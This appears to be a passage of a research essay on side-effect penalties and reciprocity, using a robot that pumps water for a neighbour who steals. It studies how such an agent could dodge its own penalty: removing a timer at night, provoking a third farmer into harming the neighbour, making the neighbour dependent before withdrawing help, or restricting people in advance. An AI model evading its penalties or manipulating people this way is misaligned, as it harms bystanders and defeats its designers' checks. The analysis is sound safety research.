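The farm is closer to the experiment in *Winners Don't Punish* (Dreber, Rand and colleagues, 2008), in which 104 people in Boston played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. After each round, there was a 0.75 chance of another. A player could cooperate, paying 1 unit to give the other player 2 units in one version or 3 in another, or defect, taking 1 unit from the other player. In half of the sessions, players could also pay 1 unit to make the other player lose 4.

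| Benefit of cooperation | Decisions to cooperate, no punishment | Decisions to cooperate, punishment available |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 21.2% | 52.4% |
| 3 units | 43.0% | 59.7% |

The option to punish increased cooperation but had no significant effect on average earnings. Players who punished more earned less, and the five highest earners in the 2-unit version never punished. High earners tended to respond to defection by defecting, and low earners by punishing.

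Defecting in this game takes something from the other player as well as withholding help, and no player could simply do nothing, so the result doesn't show that withdrawing help alone works better than punishment. If players could do nothing, the payoffs imply that withdrawal would fail to deter defection in the 2-unit version. Two cooperators earn 1 each per round, and a defector whose partner does nothing also earns 1, by taking it from the partner, so defecting would never leave a player worse off than cooperating. In the 3-unit version, cooperators earn 2 each per round, while a defector gets 4 in the first round and 1 in each later round. Withdrawal would then deter defection if the chance of another round were at least (4 − 2)/(4 − 1) = 0.67, and the game's 0.75 chance is just enough.

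The sessions without punishment also show that a high enough δ doesn't guarantee cooperation. Lasting cooperation was an equilibrium in both versions, as Dreber and colleagues note, yet people cooperated in fewer than half of their decisions. Under the folk theorem, constant defection is also an outcome that patient players can sustain. So a neighbour whose δ is above 0.67 may still steal, for instance because they doubt that the robot will keep pumping for an honest neighbour.

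*When Punishment Pays* objects that Dreber and colleagues' experiment forced people to choose between punishing and cooperating, whereas most experiments let them punish after deciding whether to cooperate. It also argues that punishment has little purpose in pairs, because ceasing to cooperate already affects only the person who defected, and tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, can sustain full cooperation. In larger groups, punishment is useful because it can single out one member. Both points weaken the general claim that winners don't punish, but the second supports withdrawing help when a single neighbour defects.

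Low earnings may also be a cause of punishment rather than a result of it. *Punishment as a Means of Competition* reports a group game in which players who had earned less than the others by the later rounds imposed more punishment. Dreber and colleagues had tried to rule out bad luck with partners by looking only at how people responded to a defection, and the correlation between punishing and earning less remained. That doesn't rule out that players punished because they were already behind.

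Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, paired players who could punish heavily with players who could punish only lightly, which resembles a strong machine dealing with a person. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating if their partner had cooperated. Punishing them as well brought no further benefit, and in some circumstances it made them more likely to defect and retaliate. Raihani and Bshary describe similar results from other two-player studies, and in some of them punished players cooperated less afterwards.

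These results count against punishment, but they also pose a problem for permanent withdrawal. Deterrence works on a neighbour who has not yet stolen and fears losing the pump. After a theft, cooperation from the other side seems most likely to change the neighbour's conduct. A robot that resumes pumping after three days gives the neighbour some cooperation to respond to, while one that never pumps again does not.

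### Refusing help and choosing partners

Some experiments come closer to pure withdrawal. *Reciprocity and exclusion in informal financial institutions* studied rotating savings groups, in which members pay into a fund that goes to each of them in turn. In the basic version, the average contribution rate was 0.04 when the recipient had previously failed to contribute to the member deciding, and at least 0.33 otherwise. Withholding payment saved members money, and they did it readily without being told to. A formal rule banning payments to such recipients didn't significantly increase contributions in this version. Overall contribution rates were still modest, so the threat of exclusion was far from a complete deterrent.

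People also withdraw help when doing so lowers their own earnings. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) matched participants with either a generous co-player or an extortioner, who demands an excessive share of the gains from cooperation. The extortioners earned more than each of their human opponents. But extortioners earned less than generous co-players, because people refused to cooperate fully with extortioners. Refusing lowered people's own earnings, but it lowered the extortioner's by more. Withdrawal made exploitation less profitable without stopping it. Withdrawing is easier for the robot, because each day without pumping saves its side 1.

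Punishment may be prominent in the laboratory partly because participants lack other options. Raihani and Bshary report that people outside the laboratory often decline to punish offenders and instead withhold help from them, avoid them or expel them from the group. In *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment* (2026), the most common strategy was never to punish. Of the people who followed it, 72% were unwilling to pay for punishment but said they would have cut someone's bonus at no cost to themselves.

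Raihani and Bshary don't count withholding help as punishment. They reserve the word for acts that leave the punisher worse off, at least for a time, because such acts are hard to explain by evolution. Other researchers do include withheld benefits. The dispute affects how we should read claims that punishment works, since most of the evidence concerns people who pay to harm others, which an agent limited to inaction can't do.

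Exclusion is more powerful when several people join in. Fehr and Gächter quote an account of the British miners' strike of 1984, in which strikers expelled strike-breakers from football teams, bands and choirs, and left them to sing alone in chapel. They also describe a model by David Hirshleifer and Eric Rasmusen in which group members can ostracise anyone who defects. Purely selfish players then cooperate in every round but the last, and the threat is credible because ostracising defectors is in the members' own interest.

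Whether withdrawing help deters theft depends on what other helpers do. Suppose a second robot on the farm also gives the neighbour 3 a day and stops when the first one does. A thief then loses 6 a day, and the threshold for withdrawal falls from 0.67 to 2/6, or 0.33. Suppose instead there is no second robot, but another farmer will give the thief water worth 1 a day once the pump stops. The thief then loses only 2 a day, no more than the stolen water is worth, so withdrawal no longer deters them, however patient they are.

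## Comparing with learning agents built to reciprocate

So far, the robot has stopped pumping because its designer wrote that rule. Researchers have also trained agents to learn when to help and when to stop, usually by adding a reward for treating others as they have treated the agent. Such a reward requires a kindness score with a zero point. An inaction baseline sets zero at doing nothing, but several reciprocity rewards set it at what an agent usually does, so a robot that stops its usual help scores below zero.

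### Matching another agent's niceness

Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained two kinds of agent side by side. Innovators learn only from the reward of the game. Imitators also receive a reward for being as "nice" as the innovator. If N is the niceness score of an agent's recent actions, this extra reward is

−(N(imitator) − N(innovator))²

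The imitator's reward reaches its maximum of zero when its score matches the innovator's. The imitator loses the same amount whether it is kinder or less kind than the innovator by a given margin. Older actions count for less, so an offence affects the reward less over time.

In one version, the researchers wrote the score by hand for each game. In Coins, two players move around a small grid and each owns the coins of one colour. A player gains 1 for collecting any coin and loses 2 when the other player takes one of its coins. An action scores −1 if it takes the other player's coin and 0 otherwise, so the score counts only harm done. In Cleanup, agents eat apples that grow only if somebody clears waste from a river. Here the score counts only help, with 1 for an action that removes waste and 0 for any other.

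If we score the farm in these two ways on a day when the neighbour raids the tank and does nothing for the robot, the robot's matching reward is as follows.

| Robot's action | Score counts only harm, as in Coins | Score counts only help, as in Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| Pumps | −1 | −1 |
| Does nothing | −1 | 0 |
| Damages the crop, pump off | 0 | 0 |

The harm-only score ignores withheld help, as a decrease-only penalty with an inaction baseline does. But here, that pushes the robot towards damaging the crop, because stopping the pump doesn't make the scores equal. With the help-only score, stopping the pump does make them equal. But an honest neighbour who gives the robot nothing also scores 0, so the robot has the same reason to stop pumping for them.

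### Learning what counts as nice

In the other version, a neural network learns the score. The niceness of an action a in state s is

n(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the total reward the imitator can expect when the innovator is in state s, averaged over what the innovator usually does there. Q(s, a) is the same expectation once the innovator has taken action a. The zero point is therefore the innovator's usual conduct. If the innovator usually cleans the river on reaching it, walking past the waste scores below zero, even though the innovator has harmed nothing.

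The network learns only from the innovator's actions, but it also scores the imitator's. This requires both agents to have the same possible actions and the same payoffs, and Eccles and colleagues say the method doesn't apply to asymmetric games. The farm is asymmetric because the robot can pump water for the neighbour, but the neighbour has no pump.

In Coins, the learned scores over 100 episodes averaged −0.35 for taking the other player's coin and close to 0 both for collecting one's own coin and for collecting nothing. So in this game too, the learned score reflected little besides harm, perhaps because the only way to help the other player is to leave their coins alone.

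Both versions produced more cooperation than selfish agents playing together. In Coins, players earned more in total and collected a larger share of their own coins. They did less well than approximate Markov tit-for-tat, an earlier method by Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich that learns one cooperative and one defecting policy and switches between them. Eccles and colleagues think the abrupt switch makes the response to a defection clearer, so the other player learns from it more easily.

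In Cleanup, which had five agents, the innovator periodically went to clear waste and several imitators joined it, which kept apples growing for everyone. When the researchers trained copies of this innovator together without imitators, the copies soon cleaned less and earned less. An imitator that responds to a free rider by cleaning less withdraws help from the free rider, but also from the other imitators. The agents could also fine one another, but the hand-coded score did not include fines.

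In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are other apples nearby. Selfish groups picked the average apple a tenth of the way through the episode, compared with halfway for a steady harvest. Groups with imitators also picked too early at the start of training, but then recovered. The hand-coded score, which counted the apples left around each one picked, led to a larger and faster recovery than the learned score.

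### Value influence on the farm

In *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) argue that an agent that merely cares about others can't change how a selfish partner behaves. They make this objection to several methods, including the empathic agents of Bussmann and colleagues. Their own agents, called Reciprocators, try to make harmful actions less rewarding for whoever takes them.

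The method starts from value influence, which measures how one agent's action changes another's prospects. For agent i's effect on agent j,

value influence = Q_j(actual actions) − Σ π_i(a) × Q_j(i takes a instead, others unchanged)

The sum runs over the actions open to agent i, and π_i(a) is the probability that i takes action a in that situation. So the baseline is the average result of i's usual behaviour.

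Suppose the robot has pumped on 90% of days and done nothing on the rest. On a day when the neighbour steals, the neighbour has 9 if the robot pumps and 6 if it does nothing, so the baseline is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 6 = 8.7.

| Robot's action | Neighbour's welfare | Decrease-only deviation from inaction | Value influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps | 9 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Stops pumping | 6 | 0 | −2.7 |
| Locks the tank, pump off | 4 | 2 | −4.7 |
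| Damages the crop, pump off | 3 | 3 | −5.7 |

The neighbour's loss from the robot stopping the pump now counts almost as heavily as the further loss from crop damage. If the robot could pump and damage the crop on the same day, the neighbour would have 6, and the value influence would be −2.7, exactly as if the robot had only stopped pumping. Value influence no longer distinguishes harming the neighbour from ceasing to help. It also no longer distinguishes a pump from an open gate, provided the robot supplies water equally often with either.

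The scores depend instead on the robot's habits. If the robot pumps on a fraction p of days, pumping has an influence of 3(1 − p) and stopping has an influence of −3p. A robot that pumps on 10% of days scores +2.7 for pumping and −0.3 for stopping. The more reliable the robot has been, the less credit it gets for helping and the more a day off counts as harm. This resembles Rohin Shah's proposal to compare an agent's behaviour with what people expected of it, except that the baseline comes from the robot's record rather than from asking the neighbour what they expected.

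### The influence balance

A Reciprocator keeps a running account of influence in both directions. After each step,

new balance = old balance + other's influence on the Reciprocator − Reciprocator's influence on the other

A negative balance means that the other agent has done more harm than it has received. The reciprocal reward for the next action is

reciprocal reward = balance × Reciprocator's influence on the other

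The product of two negative numbers is positive, so harming an agent with a negative balance earns a reward, as does helping one with a positive balance.

Suppose the balance starts at 0 and the neighbour has never stolen before. On Monday the neighbour takes water worth 2 to the robot's side while the robot pumps. The neighbour's influence is −2 and the robot's is +0.3, so the balance becomes −2 − 0.3 = −2.3. On Tuesday, pumping earns a reciprocal reward of −2.3 × 0.3 = −0.69, and stopping earns −2.3 × −2.7 = 6.21. If the robot stops and the neighbour is honest that day, the balance rises to −2.3 + 2.7 = 0.4, and on Wednesday the robot has a reason to pump again.

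If the neighbour keeps stealing, each day without the pump raises the balance by only 0.7. After four such days the balance is 0.5, and the robot resumes pumping despite the thefts. In the long run, a robot that pumps when the balance is positive and stops when it is negative will pump for this thief on about 23% of days. The thief then averages 4 + 2 + 0.7 = 6.7 a day, the same as an honest neighbour who gets pumped water on 90% of days (4 + 2.7).

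So this neighbour loses nothing in the long run by stealing, and an impatient neighbour comes out slightly ahead because the stolen water comes before the lost help. Under the balance, a defector loses as much as the robot lost, which deters them only if that is more than they gained. This is true in Coins, where a thief gains 1 from a stolen coin and its owner loses 2, but not on the farm, where the water is worth the same to both sides. The permanent withdrawal considered earlier is harsher and leaves a thief with 6.

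### How Reciprocators fared

Zhou and colleagues tested the method in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where a naive learner considers only its own reward and treats its opponent as part of the environment. The table gives average rewards. A value near −1 indicates steady cooperation, and two naive learners, which end up defecting, score close to −2. The third kind of agent, MFOS, first plays through many complete training runs against its opponents.

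| Pairing | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner and naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| Reciprocator and naive learner | −1.03 | −1.06 |
| MFOS and naive learner | −0.65 | −1.88 |
| MFOS and Reciprocator | −0.98 | −1.06 |

The Reciprocator got the naive learner to cooperate without exploiting it much. It lost only slightly to MFOS, which exploited the naive learner heavily.

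When the agents learned from sampled games instead of exact formulas, the Reciprocator's cooperation rose and fell in cycles. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the baseline. As the naive learner settles into cooperating, its actions stop differing from its average behaviour, so its influence falls to 0. The reciprocal reward fades and the Reciprocator starts to exploit its partner. The partner then defects more often, which revives the reciprocal reward. On the farm, a neighbour who is honest every day would likewise earn no credit for honesty.

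In the game Coins, a naive learner paired with a Reciprocator collected a larger share of its own coins than one paired with MFOS. MFOS mostly won by reaching the coins first. Two Reciprocators quickly learned to leave each other's coins alone and earned a reward of about 8 per 32 steps, compared with a reported 2 or so for an older method that had to model its opponent's learning.

The baselines in these experiments draw on several past episodes and update only periodically. Zhou and colleagues explain that an opponent could easily manipulate baselines that followed its latest behaviour, because each change in its conduct would immediately become part of the baseline. But periodic updating also means that a Reciprocator judges a partner who has really changed by an out-of-date record. The method also assumes that each agent can observe the other's rewards, which the robot could only estimate.

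### Adding an impact penalty to a reciprocal reward

A designer could combine the two approaches, using the reciprocal reward to motivate a response and an impact penalty to restrain it. In the earlier Tuesday example, the balance is −2.3 and a neighbour tries to steal a second time. The penalty is decrease-only and uses the stepwise inaction baseline, and the reciprocal reward has a weight of 1, as in Coins.

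| Response | Reciprocal reward | Gain to the robot's side, compared with doing nothing | Impact penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump | −0.69 | −1 | 0 |
| Stop pumping | 6.21 | 0 | 0 |
| Lock the tank, pump off | 10.81 | 1.5 | 2β |
| Damage the crop, pump off | 13.11 | −1 | 3β |

Counting only that day's reward, the robot locks the tank if β is below 3.05 and only stops pumping if β is higher. Without the reciprocal reward, it would stop locking the tank once β reached 0.75. The combination therefore lets a designer set a fairly high β without leaving the tank open to thieves. A bonus for pumping would have to exceed 7.9 to keep the pump running at these higher values of β.

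The result is sensitive to the weight on reciprocity. With the weight of 5 that Zhou and colleagues used in the prisoner's dilemma, the robot damages the crop if β is below 9, locks the tank if β is between 9 and 12.25, and stops pumping if β is higher. The reciprocal reward grows with the size of the retaliation, and only the next day's balance reflects whether the robot has done enough. Zhou and colleagues chose their weights by hand and list this among the method's limitations.

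These thresholds were calculated, not measured in experiments. The Reciprocators and imitators had no impact penalty, and the penalised agents that Krakovna, Turner and their colleagues tested never faced anyone who defected against them.

### Withdrawal without a penalty or a reciprocity term

Purely self-interested agents can also learn to withdraw help. In Bakker, Everett and colleagues (2021), *Modelling Cooperation in Network Games with Spatio-Temporal Complexity*, four agents each own a station on a supply chain and earn a reward of 1 for every item they process. Processing an item has a 25% chance of breaking the station. Repairing it takes two agents, one at the station and one on a nearby repair tile, so the helper must leave its own work.

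The agents learned only from their own earnings. Those further down the chain helped first, because items could reach them only through working stations. Agents further up later learned to help in return, since a helper whose own station was broken had no reason to keep helping.

After training, Bakker and colleagues replaced the third agent with one that had trained where stations soon repaired themselves, so it had never learned to help. The replacement did no repairs for the fourth agent, and the fourth agent stopped repairing the replacement's station. Each repair is a new act of help, so stopping is inaction, and an inaction baseline would not have penalised it.

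Bakker and colleagues interpret this as tit-for-tat reciprocity, but a simpler rule could also explain it. The fourth agent gains from a working third station only while its own station works, so it may just have learned to help when its own station is working. An agent following this rule would also stop helping a partner who was willing to help but delayed. The experiment also doesn't show a preference for mild responses, because no agent could damage a station or lock anyone out.

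The withdrawal also depended on the agents needing one another. When stations could repair themselves, reciprocity fell and the group did not earn significantly more. Agents that always trained at the same station never learned to help. In a chain that split into two branches, an agent alone on its branch earned about 4 per episode, because no agent further down needed its station. The two agents on the other branch repaired each other's stations and earned about 56 and 49. The irrigation robot needs nothing from its neighbour, so it would not learn to pump out of self-interest.

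### Newer reciprocity methods

Recent methods differ in how they judge a partner and how they respond to defection. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) train an agent without using other agents' rewards. The agent predicts how its opponent will respond to an action, then estimates how the opponent will fare by applying its own value function with the roles reversed. It learns one policy that adds this estimate to its own value and another that subtracts it, and switches between them according to how cooperative the opponent has been.

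The agent therefore either cooperates or tries to make its opponent worse off, and has no policy of leaving them alone. If the robot subtracted the neighbour's welfare with a weight of α, it would prefer damaging the crop to doing nothing once α exceeded β + 1/3. According to Morri and colleagues, a single agent that switches in this way can get ordinary learners to cooperate when they would otherwise defect. Their games have only two players, so it is obvious who defected, and both players must have the same actions available.

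*Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a collection of test environments, uses another baseline of usual behaviour. Each agent compares its partner's latest action with the average of the partner's last five, and responds more strongly to partners it depends on. If a neighbour stole the same amount every day for five days, an agent would treat the same theft on the sixth day as normal.

Reputation can replace the extra reward. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) train an agent to trace how its actions change its reputation with third parties, and how that reputation later affects its reward. This could give a robot with many neighbours a reason to treat each of them well, but only if they watch one another's dealings.

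### Language models offered sanctions

Language models can already choose between helping, withholding and punishing without being trained to. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven agents play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Members of the sanctioning group could spend 1 token to give another member 1 token or take 3 from them.

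| Players | Average contribution out of 20 | Punishments for each reward given |
|---|---|---|
| People in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning setting | 12.57 | 0.88 |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 0.60 |

Every model gave more rewards than punishments, whereas people mostly punished. If a group rewards contributors but not free riders, the free riders lose only a possible benefit, much as a thief loses the pump. But identities changed every round, so no agent could keep withholding benefits from a known defector. The researchers ran the experiments in early 2025, so newer models may behave differently. The o3-mini result at the high setting comes from a single run.

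Llama's high contributions don't prove that rewards sustained cooperation, because language models often keep contributing anyway. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found that open-weight models' contributions seldom declined over ten rounds, whereas people's usually do. Adding costly punishment lowered contributions in four of nine models. Teo's working draft on small Qwen 2.5 models, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), likewise reports no gain in cooperation from a punishment stage. Such results can depend on trivial details of the prompt. In Bin Tareaf's prisoner's dilemma, reversing the order of the two actions in the prompt cut one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

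Training can make cooperation depend more on sanctions. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to work in teams of up to nine agents with a shared reward. During training, its contributions in a game without punishment fell from 81% to 31%. When agents could punish, contributions stayed between 94% and 97%. A model that has learned to work for its own team may still free-ride in other games when nobody can sanction it.

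When agents write the rules themselves, they seem reluctant to punish one another directly. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compares rules that agents agree on through discussion with rules that an evolutionary search produces. None of the 30 discussions led to a proposal that agents should give up some of their own payoff to reduce another agent's, though the search did find such a rule. The discussions produced many penalties, but always left an overseer or the simulation to administer them. The equivalent on the farm would be for the robot to report the theft to its owner and leave any penalty to them.

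## Testing for gaming by the defector and by the agent

Suppose the robot reports the theft to its owner, and the owner then damages the neighbour's crop. The robot didn't touch the crop, but if it had stayed idle, the owner wouldn't have heard about the theft and the crop would be intact. A designer has to decide whether the robot's penalty should cover what the owner chose to do. This choice affects how a neighbour can exploit the robot and how the robot can evade its own penalty.

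### Other people's reactions

In 2018, Alex Turner asked when we can say that we didn't start a forest fire in California. We might light it ourselves, persuade someone to light it, unintentionally provoke someone into lighting it, or set off a long chain of events that ends in a fire. In each case, the fire happens if we act and not otherwise. An agent held responsible for all of these fires has a reason to control anyone who might start one. Turner called an agent "clingy" if it avoids certain effects itself and also stops other people from causing them. This interference can arise even under an inaction baseline, because people react to what the agent does.

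His model has two players, a human H and a machine M, with policies π_H and π_M. Let effects(π_H, π_M) be the set of everything that follows, at once or later, when they carry out these policies. If each player makes only one choice, Turner penalises the machine for

effects(π_H, π_M) − effects(π_H, ∅)

where ∅ means that the machine does nothing, and the minus sign removes every effect that also appears in the second set.

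Over several rounds, the human can respond to the machine. An owner who receives no report leaves the crop alone, so under this formula the robot incurs a penalty for the damage. Turner thought this ignored the human's right to change their mind, so he replaced the formula with

effects(π_H|π_M, π_M) − effects(π_H|π_M, ∅)

Here π_H|π_M is what the human does after watching the machine carry out its policy. In the comparison world, the human acts as if the machine had acted, but the machine does nothing. The owner now damages the crop in both worlds, so the robot's penalty no longer includes that damage.

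The second formula fails when the human's choice depends on something the machine has moved. Suppose the machine pushes a vase within the human's reach and the human decides to break it. In the comparison world the vase never moved, so the human can't break it, and the machine incurs a penalty for the human's decision. Turner's final version compares, for each turn, a world where the machine follows its plan up to that turn with one where it stops a turn earlier. By the time the human breaks the vase, it is within reach in both worlds. Turner also counts only effects that actually occur. Otherwise, a machine that pushed a vase off a table and caught it would incur a penalty for a breakage that never happened.

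In this version, an effect escapes the penalty only if the same thing would have happened to the same object at the same time and in the same way. So a robot is still penalized if it drives over a crop just before a fire would have burned it. But Turner assumed a machine that predicts everything perfectly and can identify every other agent, and he doubted that designers could reliably meet the second condition.

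Turner concluded that there was a trade-off: penalizing the machine for people's reactions gives it a reason to keep people from doing anything, but not penalizing it for them lets it avoid penalties by getting people to act for it, for instance by threatening them. He saw no way to distinguish, without value judgements, a machine that forces someone at gunpoint to break a vase from one whose action is followed by someone breaking a vase for their own reasons. He suspected that any neat solution would either give the players unequal information in the comparison world at each step or use some equivalent of the Shapley value, a formula for dividing the credit for a joint result among the players.

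Krakovna liked the turn-by-turn version and suggested extending it to anything in the environment that reacts to the agent. She agreed that ignoring human reactions could be very bad, because the agent could then produce its effects through people. But she was less sure that counting them would lead an agent to immobilise everyone, since immobilising people is also a large effect, and thought it might just make the agent careful not to influence people unduly. She saw a different trade-off: the stepwise comparison prevents offsetting but allows manipulation, while comparison with a machine that never acted does the reverse. She also noted that an agent could avoid the penalty by using effects too complex for the designer's model to predict.

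### A theft from a third farmer

Now suppose that when the water stops, the neighbour starts raiding a third farmer's tank as well as the robot's. The neighbour gains water worth 2 and spills the same amount, so the third farmer loses 4. The penalty is decrease-only, uses the stepwise inaction baseline and adds up each person's losses separately.

| Robot's response | Penalty if it answers for the raid | Penalty if it does not |
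|---|---|---|
| Stops pumping | 0 | 0 |
| Closes the gate | 5β | 3β |

With a pump, it makes no difference whether we count the neighbour's reaction, because stopping is the same as doing nothing, and so the raid is part of the baseline however easily the robot could have predicted it. With a gate, if we count the reaction, the neighbour falls from 9 to 8 and the third farmer loses 4, for a total loss of 5. If we leave it out, the neighbour raids the third farmer in both worlds, and only the 3 units of ditch water count.

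The difference of 2β comes entirely from the spilled water. If the neighbour spilled nothing, the third farmer would lose 2, the total would be 3β either way, and the theft would only move part of the loss from one person to another. A designer who thinks an innocent farmer's loss is worse than a thief's would have to give the two people different weights.

If the robot is held responsible for the raid, it has a reason to make the raid impossible. Krakovna argued that under the stepwise baseline, the agent has no reason to restrain people after it has acted, because their reactions are by then part of the baseline. Before acting, it will prefer actions that lead people to change less in response, which she thought desirable on the whole. Turner agreed that a reasonable person would do this well, but worried about an agent that restricts people in advance as tightly as it can.

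On the day before it closes the gate, the robot on the farm could take either kind of precaution. It could put a lock on the third farmer's tank, or it could take away the cart that the neighbour would need to carry water home. The neighbour has no use for the cart while the gate is open, so a forecast of inaction shows no loss and the robot incurs no penalty for taking it. Closing the gate the next day then incurs a penalty of 3β instead of 5β. If the robot's side loses 0.5 by taking either precaution, that precaution is worthwhile once β is above 0.25, and the penalty gives the robot no reason to prefer locking the tank to taking the cart.

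If the robot isn't penalised for how people react to its actions, it can harm the neighbour through somebody else. Damaging the crop directly incurs a penalty of 3β. Telling a hot-tempered third farmer that the neighbour has been taking their water may lead to the same damage with no penalty. The message might also be true and useful, which makes it hard to forbid.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* proposes removing the agent's motive for influencing people instead of penalising the influence. It calls parts of the world "delicate" if they are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as the preferences of people who use a recommendation system. Its training method leaves the agent with no incentive to control these parts, provided that designers can estimate the relevant causal effects. If we treated the neighbour's intentions as delicate, the robot would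 gain nothing by frightening the neighbour or turning others against them, but it would also gain nothing by deterring theft, since deterrence works by changing those intentions.

### How the neighbour can use the baseline

The neighbour can exploit the difference between renewed and standing help by fitting a timer to the pump, so that stopping the water incurs a penalty of 3β. Suppose β is high enough that the robot neither cancels the timer nor locks its tank. With a daily discount factor of 0.9, an honest neighbour expects a total of 70, and a thief whose water stops after the first day expects 63. With the timer, the thief expects 9 a day indefinitely, for a total of 90. The timer raises the thief's total by 27 and makes theft the better choice for someone whom the threat of withdrawal would have deterred.

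How high β must be to stop the robot from cancelling the timer depends on how far ahead the robot plans. Cancelling saves its side 1 a day and incurs a single penalty of 3β. A robot that considers only one day's saving won't cancel if β is above 1/3. A robot that counts all its future savings, with a discount factor of 0.9 a day, stands to gain 10, so it will cancel unless β is above 3.33.

The robot can also avoid the penalty by removing the timer in the evening. The neighbour has already had that day's water, so a one-step comparison shows no loss, and by morning the timer is missing from the baseline too. An inaction rollout prevents this by counting the water lost on later days.

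A thief can also benefit from being predictable. If the neighbour has never stolen and the robot predicts that they won't start, locking the tank takes nothing from them, so the penalty is zero at any β. Once the forecast includes a theft of 2 a day, locking the tank incurs a penalty of 2β, and a robot that takes one action a day leaves it open when β is above 0.75. The neighbour could cause this change before taking any water, by laying a hose to the tank or announcing the plan. An owner who wants the tank locked is therefore better off locking it before anyone shows an interest in taking the water. A baseline built from the neighbour's usual conduct has a similar weakness unless it updates slowly.

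People have already taken advantage of cautious self-driving cars. Drivers who know that such a car rarely takes risks may cut in front of it or refuse to give way, and there are reports of drivers bullying these cars. The cars were cautious for other reasons, so the reports aren't evidence about impact penalties in particular, but they suggest that neighbours would notice a robot's restraint.

A contract could fix in advance what counts as doing nothing. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes to price the side effects of AI agents roughly as an insurer would, and lets the contract identify the no-op. If the owner and the neighbour agreed that "doing nothing" means the pump is off, fitting a timer later wouldn't make stopping the pump a penalised act. The proposal also excludes changes that the agent alone can reverse freely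 and at once, within limits set by the contract. That could exempt closing a gate, though the neighbour would still lose water while it stayed closed.

Adjusting β during operation may give a thief another way to manipulate the agent. Overman and Bayati recalibrate the weight as the agent works, instead of fixing it, to guarantee a limit on the rate of violations. If the designer counted the neighbour's complaints as violations, a thieving neighbour could raise the weight by complaining each time the robot locked the tank.

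### Making the neighbour dependent

The robot can also make someone depend on its help before withdrawing it. Suppose there is no theft, and an honest neighbour has a welfare of 4, of which 3 comes from their own well. On Monday the robot closes the well and, we assume, replaces it the same day by pumping water worth 3, so the neighbour still has 4. On Wednesday the robot stops pumping, and the neighbour's welfare falls to 1.

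| Day | Robot's actions | Neighbour's welfare | Stepwise, one-step comparison | Stepwise, with rollout | Initial inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Closes the well and pumps | 4 | 0 | 2.7β | 0 |
| Tuesday | Pumps | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wednesday | Does nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3β, and again each day after |

With a one-step comparison, the robot takes three quarters of the neighbour's welfare and never incurs a penalty. On Monday it avoids one because the pumped water hides the loss of the well. On Wednesday the robot does nothing, and the well is closed in the baseline too, so there is again no penalty.

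Scoring each source of water separately would expose the loss on Monday, because the well water counts as a loss of 3 however much the pump supplies. But if the robot closed the well with a lid it could lift at any time, an exemption for changes the agent can easily reverse might hide the loss again.

An inaction rollout catches the loss without separate scoring. On Monday, the forecast has the robot doing nothing from Tuesday onward, so the neighbour has 4 on Monday and 1 on every later day, compared with 4 throughout if the robot had left the well alone. Under the version of the rollout by Krakovna and colleagues, with discount factor γ, the deviation is

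(1 − γ) × (0 + 3γ + 3γ² + …) = 3γ

At γ = 0.9, the penalty is 2.7β. The robot incurs it once, on Monday, whether it keeps pumping forever or stops on Wednesday. The penalty therefore discourages the robot from making the neighbour dependent but gives it no reason to keep supplying them afterwards.

The robot might want a dependent neighbour in order to deter theft. Suppose it closes the well and pumps 6 instead of 3. An honest neighbour has 7 a day, the same as with their own well and the usual help. A thief who takes water worth 2 has 9 on the first day, but only 3 once the pump stops. The minimum discount factor at which honesty is the better choice falls from 0.67 to 0.33. So a robot rewarded for preventing theft has a reason to close the well, and can do so without lowering an honest neighbour's welfare. A one-step comparison shows only a gain. With a rollout, the penalty is 2.4β, slightly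 less than before because Monday's extra water offsets part of the forecast loss.

People can become dependent on a machine without anyone planning it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes three randomised trials by Liu and colleagues, in which people worked on fraction problems or reading passages with an AI assistant and then lost access to it without warning. On the fraction task they solved 57% of the test problems, while people who had never had an assistant solved 73%. They also gave up on more problems. In their paper on the trials, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu and colleagues warn that sustained use could erode people's abilities and gradually displace them from the work.

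In these figures, people who lost the assistant's help were 16 percentage points worse off than people it had never helped. The initial inaction baseline would count that loss, but the stepwise baseline would count nothing on the day the help stopped. A rollout could have counted the loss when the help began, but only if the forecasting model accounted for the fact that help can weaken a skill. Not every such loss matters, though. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* treats delegation as harmless where the assistant is reliable and people seldom need the skill themselves.

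Another way to detect dependence is to measure control instead of welfare. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) uses empowerment, which measures how much a person's actions can determine what happens next and is formally defined as the maximum mutual information between those actions and later states. The paper studies assistants that reduce a bystander's empowerment while helping someone else, whereas most earlier work on side effects dealt with passive things such as broken objects. Closing the well would probably reduce the neighbour's empowerment on Monday, even though their welfare stayed at 4, because the robot would control most of their water.

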